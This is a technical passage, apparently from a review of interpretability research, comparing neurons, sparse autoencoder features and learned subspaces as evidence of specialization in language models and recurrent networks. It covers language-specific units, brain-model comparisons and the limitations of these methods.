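Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features with 100 random MLP neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of what each one responded to, then used it to predict activation on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. The researchers also inspected a sample of 50 of each themselves and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

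Some of the features are abstract. One fires on the names of programming functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. When Templeton and colleagues set this feature to five times its maximum activation, the model treated a multiplication function as addition and gave 3 as the result for 1 and 2. This shows that the feature can influence how the model interprets code, but it doesn't show that addition depends on the feature. The experiment also didn't test plain sums such as 86 + 15.

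Another feature responds strongly to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Korean. A dictionary can thus contain features that respond to a concept regardless of the text's language. Searching for features specific to particular languages is a good test of how much the choice between neurons and features matters, because researchers have applied the same selection score to both.

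### Neurons for one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced this score, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran each model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded the share of tokens on which each MLP neuron had a positive activation. If pₖ is this share for language k, then

LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ, where p′ₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ.

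The score is an entropy, so it is zero for a neuron that fires in only one language and largest for a neuron that fires equally often in all of them. The following table applies it to four invented neurons:

| Neuron | Korean | Japanese | Chinese | English | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.72 |
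| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Neuron C has the same score as A although it hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues therefore require that a neuron among the 1 per cent with the lowest scores also exceed a minimum activation probability in at least one language (0.515 in Llama 2 70B, the largest model they studied). *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the method depends heavily on such thresholds.

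Neuron D has the lowest score of the four, although it responds equally to Korean and Japanese. A neuron that is "language-specific" by this score may thus be specific to two languages rather than one. In Llama 2 70B, about a quarter of the neurons that Tang and colleagues found for Chinese and Japanese were shared by the two languages.

To test what the neurons do, they set them to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives some of the ratings for Llama 2 70B, by the language of the questions:

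| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Chinese and French come close to a double dissociation. Ablating the neurons for either language lowered the rating in that language by at least 1.7 points and in the other by about 0.6. French and Spanish do not dissociate, since ablating the Spanish neurons reduced the French rating almost as much as ablating the French neurons did.

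Most of the language-specific neurons in this model are near its input and output. The second layer has about 7,000 of the roughly 23,000, the last four layers have more than 1,000 each, and layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers translate each language into a common form and the last layers translate it back.

### Features for one language

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied the score to SAE features instead of neurons and called the method SAE-LAPE. They tested 15 languages, including Korean, which was not in the earlier study. Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B, for which the research group EleutherAI had trained a TopK SAE on the MLP output of each of the 16 layers. Each dictionary has 131,072 features, of which at most 32 are active on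 any token.

The formula stays the same, with pₖ now the share of tokens in language k on which a feature is active. The selection rules had to change because an average feature fires on only about 0.02 per cent of tokens (32/131,072). Andrylie and colleagues required a feature to fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of examples in some language. They then kept a feature only if its activation probability in every other language was less than half its highest. Under this last rule, a feature with neuron A's probabilities would count as Korean, and one with neuron D's would not count as specific to any language.

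Of about two million features, 540 passed. They are mostly in the middle and late layers, whereas many of the neurons in Llama 2 70B were in the second layer. This difference probably comes from the model rather than from studying features instead of neurons, because Andrylie and colleagues found that the language-specific neurons of Llama 3.2 1B are distributed similarly to these features.

Two of the Korean features, in layers 10 and 12, seem to concern King Sejong and his invention of the Korean alphabet, Hangul, but they must also fire on other text. To be selected, a feature had to fire in at least 98 per cent of the Korean examples, and hardly any of those can be about Sejong. GPT-4.1 wrote each feature's description from the 40 passages that activated it most strongly, so the description may miss most of the feature's activity. Andrylie and colleagues report that, averaged across languages,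 the descriptions had a precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64, so features often fired on text their descriptions did not cover.

To suppress a language's features, Andrylie and colleagues subtracted each feature's direction, scaled to a fifth of the feature's largest activation, from the MLP output at every token. This raised perplexity mainly in the target language. Adding the directions instead hardly affected the target language but could badly disrupt the others. Intervening on the English features, however, had little effect.

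The experimenters subtracted the same vectors whatever the language of the text, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain why perplexity rose more on Korean text, for example, than on French. For comparison, they also suppressed features shared by all 15 languages, which raised perplexity fairly evenly across them. Korean perplexity rose from 40.3 to 42.6, for example, and English from 40.1 to 41.0. Subtracting a fixed amount differs from ablation, however, because it pushes the stream in the opposite direction even at tokens where the feature was inactive. The experiment therefore tests whether the direction matters rather than whether the model needs the feature's normal activity.

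Suppressing language-specific neurons in the same way had weaker and less isolated effects, which Andrylie and colleagues attribute to features being more monosemantic. The comparison is not quite fair, because they selected neurons with the original LAPE rules, which allow several languages to share a neuron, whereas SAE-LAPE excludes shared features. Excluding shared units should make the effects more isolated whether the units are neurons or features. Applying the stricter rule to both would show how much of the difference comes from the SAE.

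In a second comparison, Andrylie and colleagues identified the language of a text by counting how many of each language's features or neurons were active. In Llama 3.2 1B, counting features worked almost as well as fastText, a standard classifier, while counting neurons worked poorly. In two Gemma 2 models, both methods were broadly comparable to fastText.

### Neurons that the entropy score misses

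LAPE depends only on whether a neuron's activation is positive. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 7 on Korean text and 3 on text in six other languages, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The activation is positive on more than 99 per cent of tokens in every language, so the neuron's LAPE is about ln 7, the highest possible value. Yet its activation is enough to distinguish Korean from the other languages.

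*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, which the discussion of lesion controls drew on for its matched random shifts, offers a remedy. It compares the whole distribution of a neuron's activations between each pair of languages. If pₖ(v) is the density of the activation v in language k, the overlap between languages k and l is

S(k, l) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₗ(v)) dv,

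which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never coincide. In the example, the overlap between Korean and any other language is about 0.05. The method then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If even that overlap is below a threshold, the neuron counts as specific to the languages in the smaller group.

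The study used the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues. On Wikipedia text, ablating neurons specific to a single language in Llama 3.1 8B did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to performance in that language as ablating neurons selected with LAPE. A per-neuron measure can favor a method that selects few neurons, but the advantage held when both methods selected the same number. In that comparison, the ratio of damage in the target languages to damage in the others was four to eight times as high as with LAPE.

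The largest gain was for English. Ablating the English neurons that LAPE had selected did no measurable damage, while ablating those from the new method raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.3. Some of these neurons take distinctive negative values on English text, which LAPE counts as inactive. In Llama 2 70B, Tang and colleagues found only 836 neurons for English but around 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. They speculated that the model needs fewer English neurons because English dominates its training, but LAPE may instead have missed many of them because it ignores distinctive negative values.

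By contrast, few neurons were specific to Chinese, and ablating them increased the loss by only 0.01. But 93 per cent of the neurons associated with Chinese were shared with other languages, most often Japanese. Ablating the 232 neurons in the Chinese-Japanese group raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. A researcher who looked only for neurons specific to one language would have concluded that Chinese had almost no specialized neurons in this model.

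SAE feature activations are never negative, so SAE-LAPE cannot miss features the way LAPE misses the English neurons. It could still miss a feature that fires equally often in two languages but much more strongly in one.

### Specific to Korean, to Hangul or to language

Studies use the term "language neurons" both for neurons specific to one language, such as Korean, and for neurons that respond to language in general. The methods for finding the two kinds select for nearly opposite properties. The localizer that contrasts sentences with non-words is meant to find the general kind, which LAPE is designed to reject. A neuron that fired on every sentence in every language, and never on sums or code, would be rejected because it would get the highest possible LAPE score, like neuron B in the table.

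The features shared by all 15 languages in the study by Andrylie and colleagues may not be specific to language. The corpora contained only text in human languages, so a feature that fires on any input would also qualify. Identifying a general language network requires a control condition that is not language, such as equations or strings of random characters.

Even a unit that seems specific to Korean may respond to the script rather than the language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this possibility for the units that LAPE and SAE-LAPE select. They transliterated sentences from non-Latin scripts into the Latin alphabet, which leaves the words and their order unchanged, and repeated the selection. If the units represented the language itself, the second selection should have found mostly the same ones.

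In Llama 3.2 1B, the units for the original and transliterated text usually had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3, for both MLP neurons and SAE features. This means that less than 30 per cent of the units in the two sets combined were in both. The units for transliterated text had almost no overlap with those for English, so Latin letters alone did not activate most of the English units. Removing accents and other diacritics from the transliterated text also changed most of the units.

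Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. For Korean and several other languages with distinctive scripts, the similarity between the units selected for normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. The selected units therefore seem to depend mainly on characters and vocabulary, and very little on grammar, so many "Korean" units may be units for the Hangul script.

Verma and colleagues found the same separation in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which understand transliterated text better. The separation is therefore probably not due only to models having seen too little transliterated text to recognize it as the same language. They also found that the model's output was most sensitive to units that stayed the same when the surface form changed. A localizer that selects the units that best distinguish Korean text may therefore miss the units that matter most for writing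 Korean.

### Sparse features in comparisons with the brain

SAE features can also help interpret the similarity between language models and the brain. When a regression predicts a voxel's response from a model's activations, we learn that the activations contain relevant information, but not what that information is. If the regression used a few interpretable features instead, their descriptions would suggest what the voxel responds to.

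*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) tested this on high-resolution brain scans of eight people who each listened to 200 varied sentences three times. The features came from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 coordinates. For each voxel, one regression selected a few features and a second estimated their weights. The second always included surprisal, a measure of how improbable a sentence is according to the model.

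They used a JumpReLU SAE with about 16,000 features and a Matryoshka SAE with about 32,000. The Matryoshka SAE learns five nested sets of features. The smallest set has to give a rough reconstruction by itself, and each larger set adds detail, so the smaller sets contain general features and the larger ones add more specific features.

The Matryoshka features predicted responses about as accurately as the dense activations, using 18 features per voxel on average. The JumpReLU features were somewhat less accurate. This comparison means little for voxels that respond to how hard a sentence is to process, because surprisal alone predicted their responses equally well. It is more informative for voxels that respond to how abstract or concrete a sentence is, because both SAE features and dense activations clearly improved on surprisal there.

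The same features recurred across participants. One that responds to descriptions of places and scenes was selected for 156 of 160 voxels tuned to abstract meaning, 20 from each participant. Lepori and colleagues also examined a group of voxels that responded reliably but that earlier work could not characterize. The features that best predicted this group's responses suggest that it is tuned to content about people. Dense activations would not have suggested this hypothesis so directly. Researchers could test it with new sentences that differ only in whether they mention people.

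Interpretable features also reveal less interesting reasons for a successful prediction. Two of the features that often predicted voxel responses fire on the first token of a sentence. Because Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature over all tokens, these two effectively measured how short the sentence was. A regression on dense activations could use sentence length without anyone noticing.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used GPT-4 to sort the features of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B into categories such as semantic and syntactic. Two people checked a sample and disagreed with 14 per cent of the labels. Semantic features alone reached 94 per cent of the highest accuracy in predicting the brain responses of eight people listening to stories, well above random sets of features with the same total variance. Guo and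 colleagues also used earlier neuroscience to predict which brain regions should respond to which kinds of meaning, such as emotion or location. The observed pattern agreed fairly well with the prediction (a rank correlation of 0.72).

These studies show that a small set of sparse features can preserve most of what a linear regression extracts from the dense activations. Like the earlier brain comparisons, this is weak evidence of specialization within the model.

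### Whether features are the model's own units

Because SAE features are fitted, they depend on the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the training texts. A claim that a model has a specialized feature for Korean is therefore more convincing if other reasonable choices produce the same feature.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out when an SAE can recover the true features of a model in superposition. They assumed a simplified SAE without biases or a sparsity penalty, and feature directions that form regular shapes, such as the three at 120 degrees in the earlier example. If the true features in that example have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the best SAE gives 0.3, 0 and 0, underestimating the strongest feature and missing the other two. They proved more generally that recovery fails unless the true features are extremely sparse, in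 which case the correct dictionary is the only optimal one. To improve recovery, they gave less weight in the loss to more polysemantic coordinates, which improved interpretability in their experiments. Nobody knows how sparse a language model's true features are, so the theorem doesn't settle whether SAEs can recover them.

#### Splitting

The number of features for a topic depends on the size of the dictionary. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in a dictionary of 1 million features, two at 4 million, and eleven at 34 million. Larger dictionaries also contained features that smaller ones lacked, such as a group of features about earthquakes. As a rule of thumb, a concept was likely to have its own feature if it occurred more than once per N tokens of training text, where N is the number of features in use. Even the largest dictionary had features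 for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all.

Feature splitting can change what a localizer finds. SAE-LAPE only considers features that fire on more than a tenth of the tokens in a language. If a dictionary divides English into many narrow features, they may all fall below this threshold, and the model will seem to have few features for English. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that English features were split this way because English dominates the text on which both the model and the SAEs were trained, and that this is why intervening on them had so little effect.

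Templeton and colleagues see feature splitting as a change of resolution, since the narrower features point in similar directions and have related meanings. One practical response is to draw conclusions only about groups of features. Guo and colleagues do this and report that their results hold for dictionaries of 8,000 to 32,000 features. This supports a claim about semantic features as a class, but it doesn't settle whether the right number of features for San Francisco is one or eleven.

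#### Absorption

Splitting leaves the general feature intact or replaces it with narrower ones, whereas absorption stops the general feature from activating on some inputs it should cover. Suppose that Korean text has a direction a, that mentions of King Sejong add a direction b, and that the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A natural dictionary contains a and b. On a mention of Sejong in Korean, both features are active at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. Another dictionary contains a and the combined direction (a + b)/√2. The combined feature can reconstruct the same vector by itself at strength √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ.

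Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "Korean" feature does not activate on mentions of Sejong. The feature's description would look correct on nearly every example. But ablating the feature would leave the information about Korean at those tokens, so the experimenter would underestimate how much the model depends on that information.

Chanin and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in trained SAEs in *A is for Absorption*, using features for the first letter of a word. A feature that usually detected words starting with a given letter failed on some of them because more specific features had absorbed the information. Matryoshka SAEs are partly a response to this. Their smallest set of features has to reconstruct the vector without the more specific ones, so a general feature that missed some cases would raise the loss. In the study by Lepori and colleagues,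 Matryoshka features predicted brain responses better than JumpReLU features, which is consistent with a better dictionary, although the two dictionaries also differed in size.

#### Different seeds

SAE training starts from random values, and different starting values can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in these values. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

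This is directly relevant to the 540 language-specific features, which come from TopK SAEs of the same size, with one dictionary per layer and a single seed. Features that fire on more than 10 per cent of the tokens in a language may well be more stable than average, because they affect the reconstruction strongly. Repeating SAE-LAPE on dictionaries from several seeds would show whether they are.

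#### Randomly initialized models

An SAE can also find interpretable features in an untrained model. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and obtained automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A random transformer still passes on information about which token it received, so an SAE can find features for single words or groups of tokens that tend to occur together.

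Scores of that kind therefore cannot show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. The comparison of 100 features with 100 neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet has this problem because it did not include a random model as a baseline. Such a baseline is even more important for language-specific features. Hangul characters have their own tokens, so an SAE trained on a random model would probably also have features that fire only on Korean text, and SAE-LAPE might select them.

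Interventions provide the best answer to this objection. A random model cannot predict Korean, so none of its features can improve or impair that prediction. The effects on perplexity that Andrylie and colleagues observed must therefore depend on something the model learned. The abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet, such as the one for functions that add, would also be hard to explain as a by-product of token identity.

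#### Reconstruction error

A search among an SAE's features misses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. In Claude 3 Sonnet, this could be as much as 35 per cent of the variance in activations. If ablating every feature related to a task doesn't impair the model's performance on it, the model may not need those features, or the unreconstructed part of the activations may carry the same information.

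The SAEs that Guo and colleagues trained explained at least 95 per cent of the variance, and the reconstruction error barely predicted brain activity (a correlation of 0.031). This is reassuring for brain comparisons, but the model may still need the information in that error for other tasks, such as arithmetic.

Experimenters can at least keep reconstruction error out of the model. Andrylie and colleagues added or subtracted feature directions in the original MLP output instead of replacing it with the reconstruction, so any damage they observed came from the features and not from a poor reconstruction.

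### What a feature does when it is active

As with a neuron, describing the text on which a feature fires shows what the feature is selective for, but not how much it affects the model's output. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, John says that he wants to be alone, and the prompt ends "John feels". The features with the greatest effect on the answer "sad" represent sadness and a wish to be alone. Two of the most active features merely respond to the word "alone" and to "be" in phrases like "want to be".

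Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tried to infer a feature's effect from the weights alone. They multiplied the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into next-token scores, to find the tokens the feature directly promotes. A feature passed their test if these tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen".

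In two Gemma 2 models, 24 and 26 per cent of features passed, averaged over layers. These figures depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so they don't estimate how many features are meaningful. Changing the thresholds had less effect on the pattern across layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features passed in the first layers and more than half did in the last. Early features in that model could be matched to the input tokens they respond to. A feature that passes neither test may still matter, for instance by changing what the next attention layer attends to.

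They then ablated 100 of the features that had passed in each of several layers, each on the text where it was most active. For each feature, they also ablated a control, which was a feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had not passed. Removing the selected feature changed the score of its top token more than removing the control did in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for selected features and at most 0.13 for controls.

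This is good evidence that the weights show what such a feature does to the next token. It also controls for size, which the lesions of residual-stream coordinates did not. But a large effect on the word "freezer" is much narrower than a function like grammar or arithmetic, which may involve hundreds of features in many layers.

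## Finding specialization with subspaces

A model's grammar features may together span a subspace that the model needs for grammar but not for arithmetic. A researcher can search for this subspace directly instead of finding the features one at a time. The researcher chooses two functions in advance, collects examples that distinguish them, and fits a division of the activation space to those examples. Saha and colleagues designed a search of this kind that also shows how much the resulting subspaces differ from the model's own units.

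### Reordering, rotating and reshaping

Let h be the vector of D activations at one layer. Saha and colleagues multiply it by a D × D matrix Q and cut the result into three blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res].

The first block is for function A, the second is for function B, and the remainder is for everything else, since a layer carries far more than two functions. To ablate function A, the experimenter sets its block, z_A, to zero and maps the result back with Q⁻¹.

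They run the search three times and give Q more freedom each time:

1. **Reordering.** Q can only change the order of the units, so each block is a set of existing units. Success means that the two functions use different units.
2. **Rotation.** Q can be any orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles. Success means that the functions occupy perpendicular subspaces, whether or not these line up with the units.
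3. **Bounded invertible map.** Q can also stretch and shear the space, within a limit on its condition number (the largest stretch divided by the smallest). The subspaces no longer have to be perpendicular.

Every reordering is an orthogonal matrix, and every orthogonal matrix is an invertible map with a condition number of 1, so whenever a stricter test succeeds, the looser ones do too. The strictest test that succeeds therefore describes how the model arranges the two functions.

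The earlier example with two rotated units fails the first test and passes the second. To see what the third adds, suppose that a layer represents two quantities, a and b, along directions 60 degrees apart:

h = a(1, 0) + b(1/2, √3/2).

Later layers can recover a and b exactly, as a = h₁ − h₂/√3 and b = 2h₂/√3. Let a = 1 and b = −3, so that h = (−0.5, −2.6), and suppose the network must output the sign of a. If the experimenter removes b by zeroing the second coordinate, later layers compute a as −0.5 and output the wrong sign. A different rotation would preserve a when b is removed, but would change b when a is removed. An invertible map that turns h into (a, b) avoids both errors. Zeroing b and mapping back gives (1, 0), and later layers recover a = 1.

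### Two ways to train the split

Saha and colleagues learn Q by gradient descent while the network's own weights stay fixed. For recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a hidden state forward, they know the correct answer to every trial. They train a linear readout f_A to produce the answers to task A from z_A alone, and a readout f_B to do the same for task B from z_B:

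L = L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λL_reg.

Here y_A and y_B are the correct answers, and the last term keeps Q within the permitted family. This objective rewards each block for containing enough information for its own task but does not penalize it for also containing information about the other task. Therefore, only the ablations can show whether the two are separate.

Pretrained language models have no such list of answers for "syntax" and "meaning". For these, Saha and colleagues use sentences that match in one respect and differ in the other. Each sentence xᵢ has a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning, and a counterpart with the same grammatical template but different content. The loss for the semantic block is

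L_A = −(1/N) Σᵢ log[exp(s(xᵢ, xᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, xⱼ⁻)/τ)],

where s is the similarity between the semantic blocks of two sentences, xᵢ⁺ is the paraphrase, the xⱼ⁻ are other sentences and τ is a constant. The loss falls as a sentence's semantic block becomes more similar to its paraphrase's and less similar to the others'. The syntactic block has the same loss, with the same-template sentence in place of the paraphrase.

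### The double-dissociation index

To score an ablation experiment, Saha and colleagues separate two kinds of damage. The selective drop is the loss of accuracy on the task whose subspace they ablated, and the collateral drop is the loss on the other task. The double-dissociation index combines the drops from both ablations:

DDI = max(0, smaller selective drop − larger collateral drop).

A strong effect in one direction cannot make up for a weak effect in the other. Damage that affects everything equally gives an index of zero.

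One of their experiments used ten recurrent networks with 256 hidden units. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a signal tells it which of the two to report. With an invertible map, ablation gave the following average accuracies, in per cent:

| Ablated part | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion subspace | 50.8 | 83.6 |
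| Colour subspace | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Remainder | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The selective drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the collateral drops are 3.6 and 2.6. The index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Since guessing gives 50 per cent, the index could hardly exceed 0.37 here, so the separation is close to complete. Ablating the remainder lowers accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the networks also depend on something the tasks share.

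Neither reordering nor rotation separated the tasks at any subspace size tested, from 2 to 50 dimensions. This would be expected if the two subspaces are not perpendicular, as in the 60-degree example, where evidence about one quantity corrupted the reading of the other.

An older method gave a misleading result in the same networks. It uses linear regression to find the single direction that best predicts each kind of evidence. These directions explained 77 per cent of the variance in motion and 76 per cent in colour, yet ablating either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore predict a quantity well without being necessary for the network's performance.

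### Recurrent networks without specialized units

The clearest case in which subspaces show specialization and single units do not comes from recurrent networks that perform 11 cognitive tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network has to point away from a stimulus, in the opposite direction, and in the other it has to report the stronger of two stimuli.

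They trained networks with two kinds of hidden unit. Softplus units apply a smooth version of the ReLU, so their output is always positive. Tanh units produce values between −1 and 1. To measure each unit's selectivity, the researchers compared how much its activation varied in the two tasks:

(Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B).

This is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A and −1 for one that varies only in task B. Its absolute value exceeded 0.5 for 74 per cent of the softplus units but only 30 per cent of the tanh units. Ablation then gave the following double-dissociation indices:

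| How the parts were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by this measure | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best reordering of units | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Single units already separate the tasks in the softplus networks. In the tanh networks, the selected units show no double dissociation, but the subspaces show a substantial one. Someone who examined only single units would have wrongly concluded that the tanh networks do not divide the two tasks between parts.

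The separation in the tanh networks is still partial. A response counts as correct if it falls within the fifth of the circle centred on the target, so random responses would be right 20 per cent of the time. Intact networks score above 95 per cent, so the highest value the index can reach in practice is between 0.75 and 0.8.

The softplus results also show that the search can miss the best map. Every rotation is an invertible map, so the best invertible map must score at least as high as the best rotation. But the search found an invertible map that scored only 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the rotation. A low index may therefore mean that training missed a good split.

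Both kinds of network apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so both have a privileged basis, but units specialize only in the kind that doesn't use tanh. This may be because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and treats positive and negative values alike, which makes training less likely to keep tasks on separate units.

### Syntax and meaning in language models

For language models, Saha and colleagues trained the split on 3,900 pairs of paraphrases from a published corpus, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a same-template counterpart for each. They then tested the split on 627 sentences from a brain-imaging study, using Gemini to write 70 paraphrases and 70 same-template sentences for each one.

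The test is retrieval. To measure syntax, they compare a sentence with one same-template sentence and 70 paraphrases, and check whether the same-template sentence is its nearest neighbour in each block. If this happens in a share p_syn of cases for the syntactic block and p_sem for the semantic block, syntax selectivity is

(p_syn − p_sem) / p_syn.

A value of 0 means that both blocks retrieve the sentence equally often, and 1 means that only the syntactic block ever does. Semantic selectivity reverses the roles, with one paraphrase among 70 same-template sentences. The results for the nearest neighbour were as follows:

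| Model | Measure | Reordering | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pythia 160M | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 410M | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

(In their main text, Saha and colleagues attribute the Pythia 410M figures to GPT-2 XL, but their caption and their full table of results show that they belong to Pythia 410M.)

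No choice of single units separates syntax from meaning well in any of the three models, but a rotation does much better. An invertible map improves on the rotation less consistently, and doesn't improve on it at all for meaning in Pythia 410M. Most of the improvement comes from no longer requiring the parts to align with single units.

This is weaker evidence than the results for recurrent networks, because Saha and colleagues did not ablate the subspaces in a language model and measure which abilities it lost. Retrieval shows that information about syntax and meaning is separable in the activations. But a network may not depend on information that is easy to read from it, as the regression directions in the motion and colour networks showed. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as the natural next step.

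The blocks may also respond to shared words. Paraphrases often repeat words from the original, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the semantic result less surprising. They consider the syntactic result more striking because same-template sentences rarely have the same token in the same position. But in one of their examples, the sentences "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting" share "through", "their" and "when". A count of matches at identical positions would not include these words if the text before them splits into a different number of tokens in each sentence.

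Because the researchers average activations over all of a sentence's tokens, a block could score well on syntax by encoding only function words, or on meaning by encoding only content words. The selectivity persists through every layer of GPT-2 XL, which would also fit this explanation, because information about individual words is present from the first layer. Sentences that share all their words but differ in structure, such as "The dog that chased the cat slept" and "The dog that the cat chased slept", would be harder to distinguish by their words alone.

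### Comparison with brain recordings

Saha and colleagues also used the blocks to predict brain activity. In the human language network, the semantic block predicted responses to sentences better than the syntactic block, and the complete activations did better than either block. In a parallel experiment, they divided the activations of image models into content (what an image depicts) and style (its texture and colours). The style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, while the content block better predicted activity in the higher areas involved in recognizing objects.

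The visual result is more informative because each block predicts some areas better than the other. In the language result, only the semantic block has an advantage, and part of that advantage may come from the test sentences. They belong to short passages on topics such as birds or clothing, so a block that encoded little more than the topic could predict some of the brain's response.

### Whether a flexible map could create the separation

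An invertible map of a 1,000-dimensional layer has a million adjustable numbers, so it might be able to separate any two functions even if the network does not. Saha and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways.

The first tests of the method used tasks that share computations. One pair involved comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, and another involved comparing stimuli with and without a cue about which input to attend to. Even with the most favourable settings, the index did not exceed 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks.

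Second, they tested the flexibility of the map in the ten motion and colour networks. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261. For each one, they generated 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching but different orientations, and these averaged 0.0009. New maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. No random map or map trained on shuffled answers reached the index of the learned map for the same network.

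Third, they shuffled the content and style labels when training on an image model, and selectivity fell to about chance. They also tried to separate the exact content of handwritten digit images from the digit category. This should be impossible, since anything that identifies the exact image also identifies the digit. The block meant for category retrieved categories no better than the content block did.

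These controls are convincing evidence that the method does not separate arbitrary functions, but they do not show that a network uses every distinction the method finds. Real labels describe real regularities in the input, and a map trained on any layer that preserves those regularities could learn to separate them, even if later layers do not use them. Ablation resolves this question for the recurrent networks, but the controls did not include a language model. An untrained version of Pythia would be a useful baseline, as random models are for sparse autoencoders.

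The limit on stretching also matters. When Saha and colleagues varied the block sizes in an image model, the split remained selective as long as neither block took up more than about 40 per cent of the dimensions, but some maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. In a retrieval test, such a map can magnify a direction that barely varies until that direction dominates the comparison between two inputs.

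In an ablation, stretching within a block cancels out when the experimenter maps the activations back, but the angle between the subspaces still matters. If the smallest angle between the ablated subspace and the rest is θ, ablation can multiply the length of the activation vector by up to 1/sin θ. This factor is about 1.15 at 60 degrees and about 11 at 5 degrees. Ablation with nearly parallel subspaces can therefore produce activations that never normally occur in the network.

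### Distributed alignment search

Another way to find a subspace is to search directly for one that, when edited, changes the model's behaviour in a predicted way. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the model might implement, then looks for a subspace that holds one of the algorithm's variables.

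The method runs the model on a base input and a source input. It rotates both activation vectors, replaces some coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates back:

h′ = Rᵀ[(I − D)Rh_base + DRh_source].

R is the rotation, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. This is activation patching in rotated coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its hidden units are

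h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20° and h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°,

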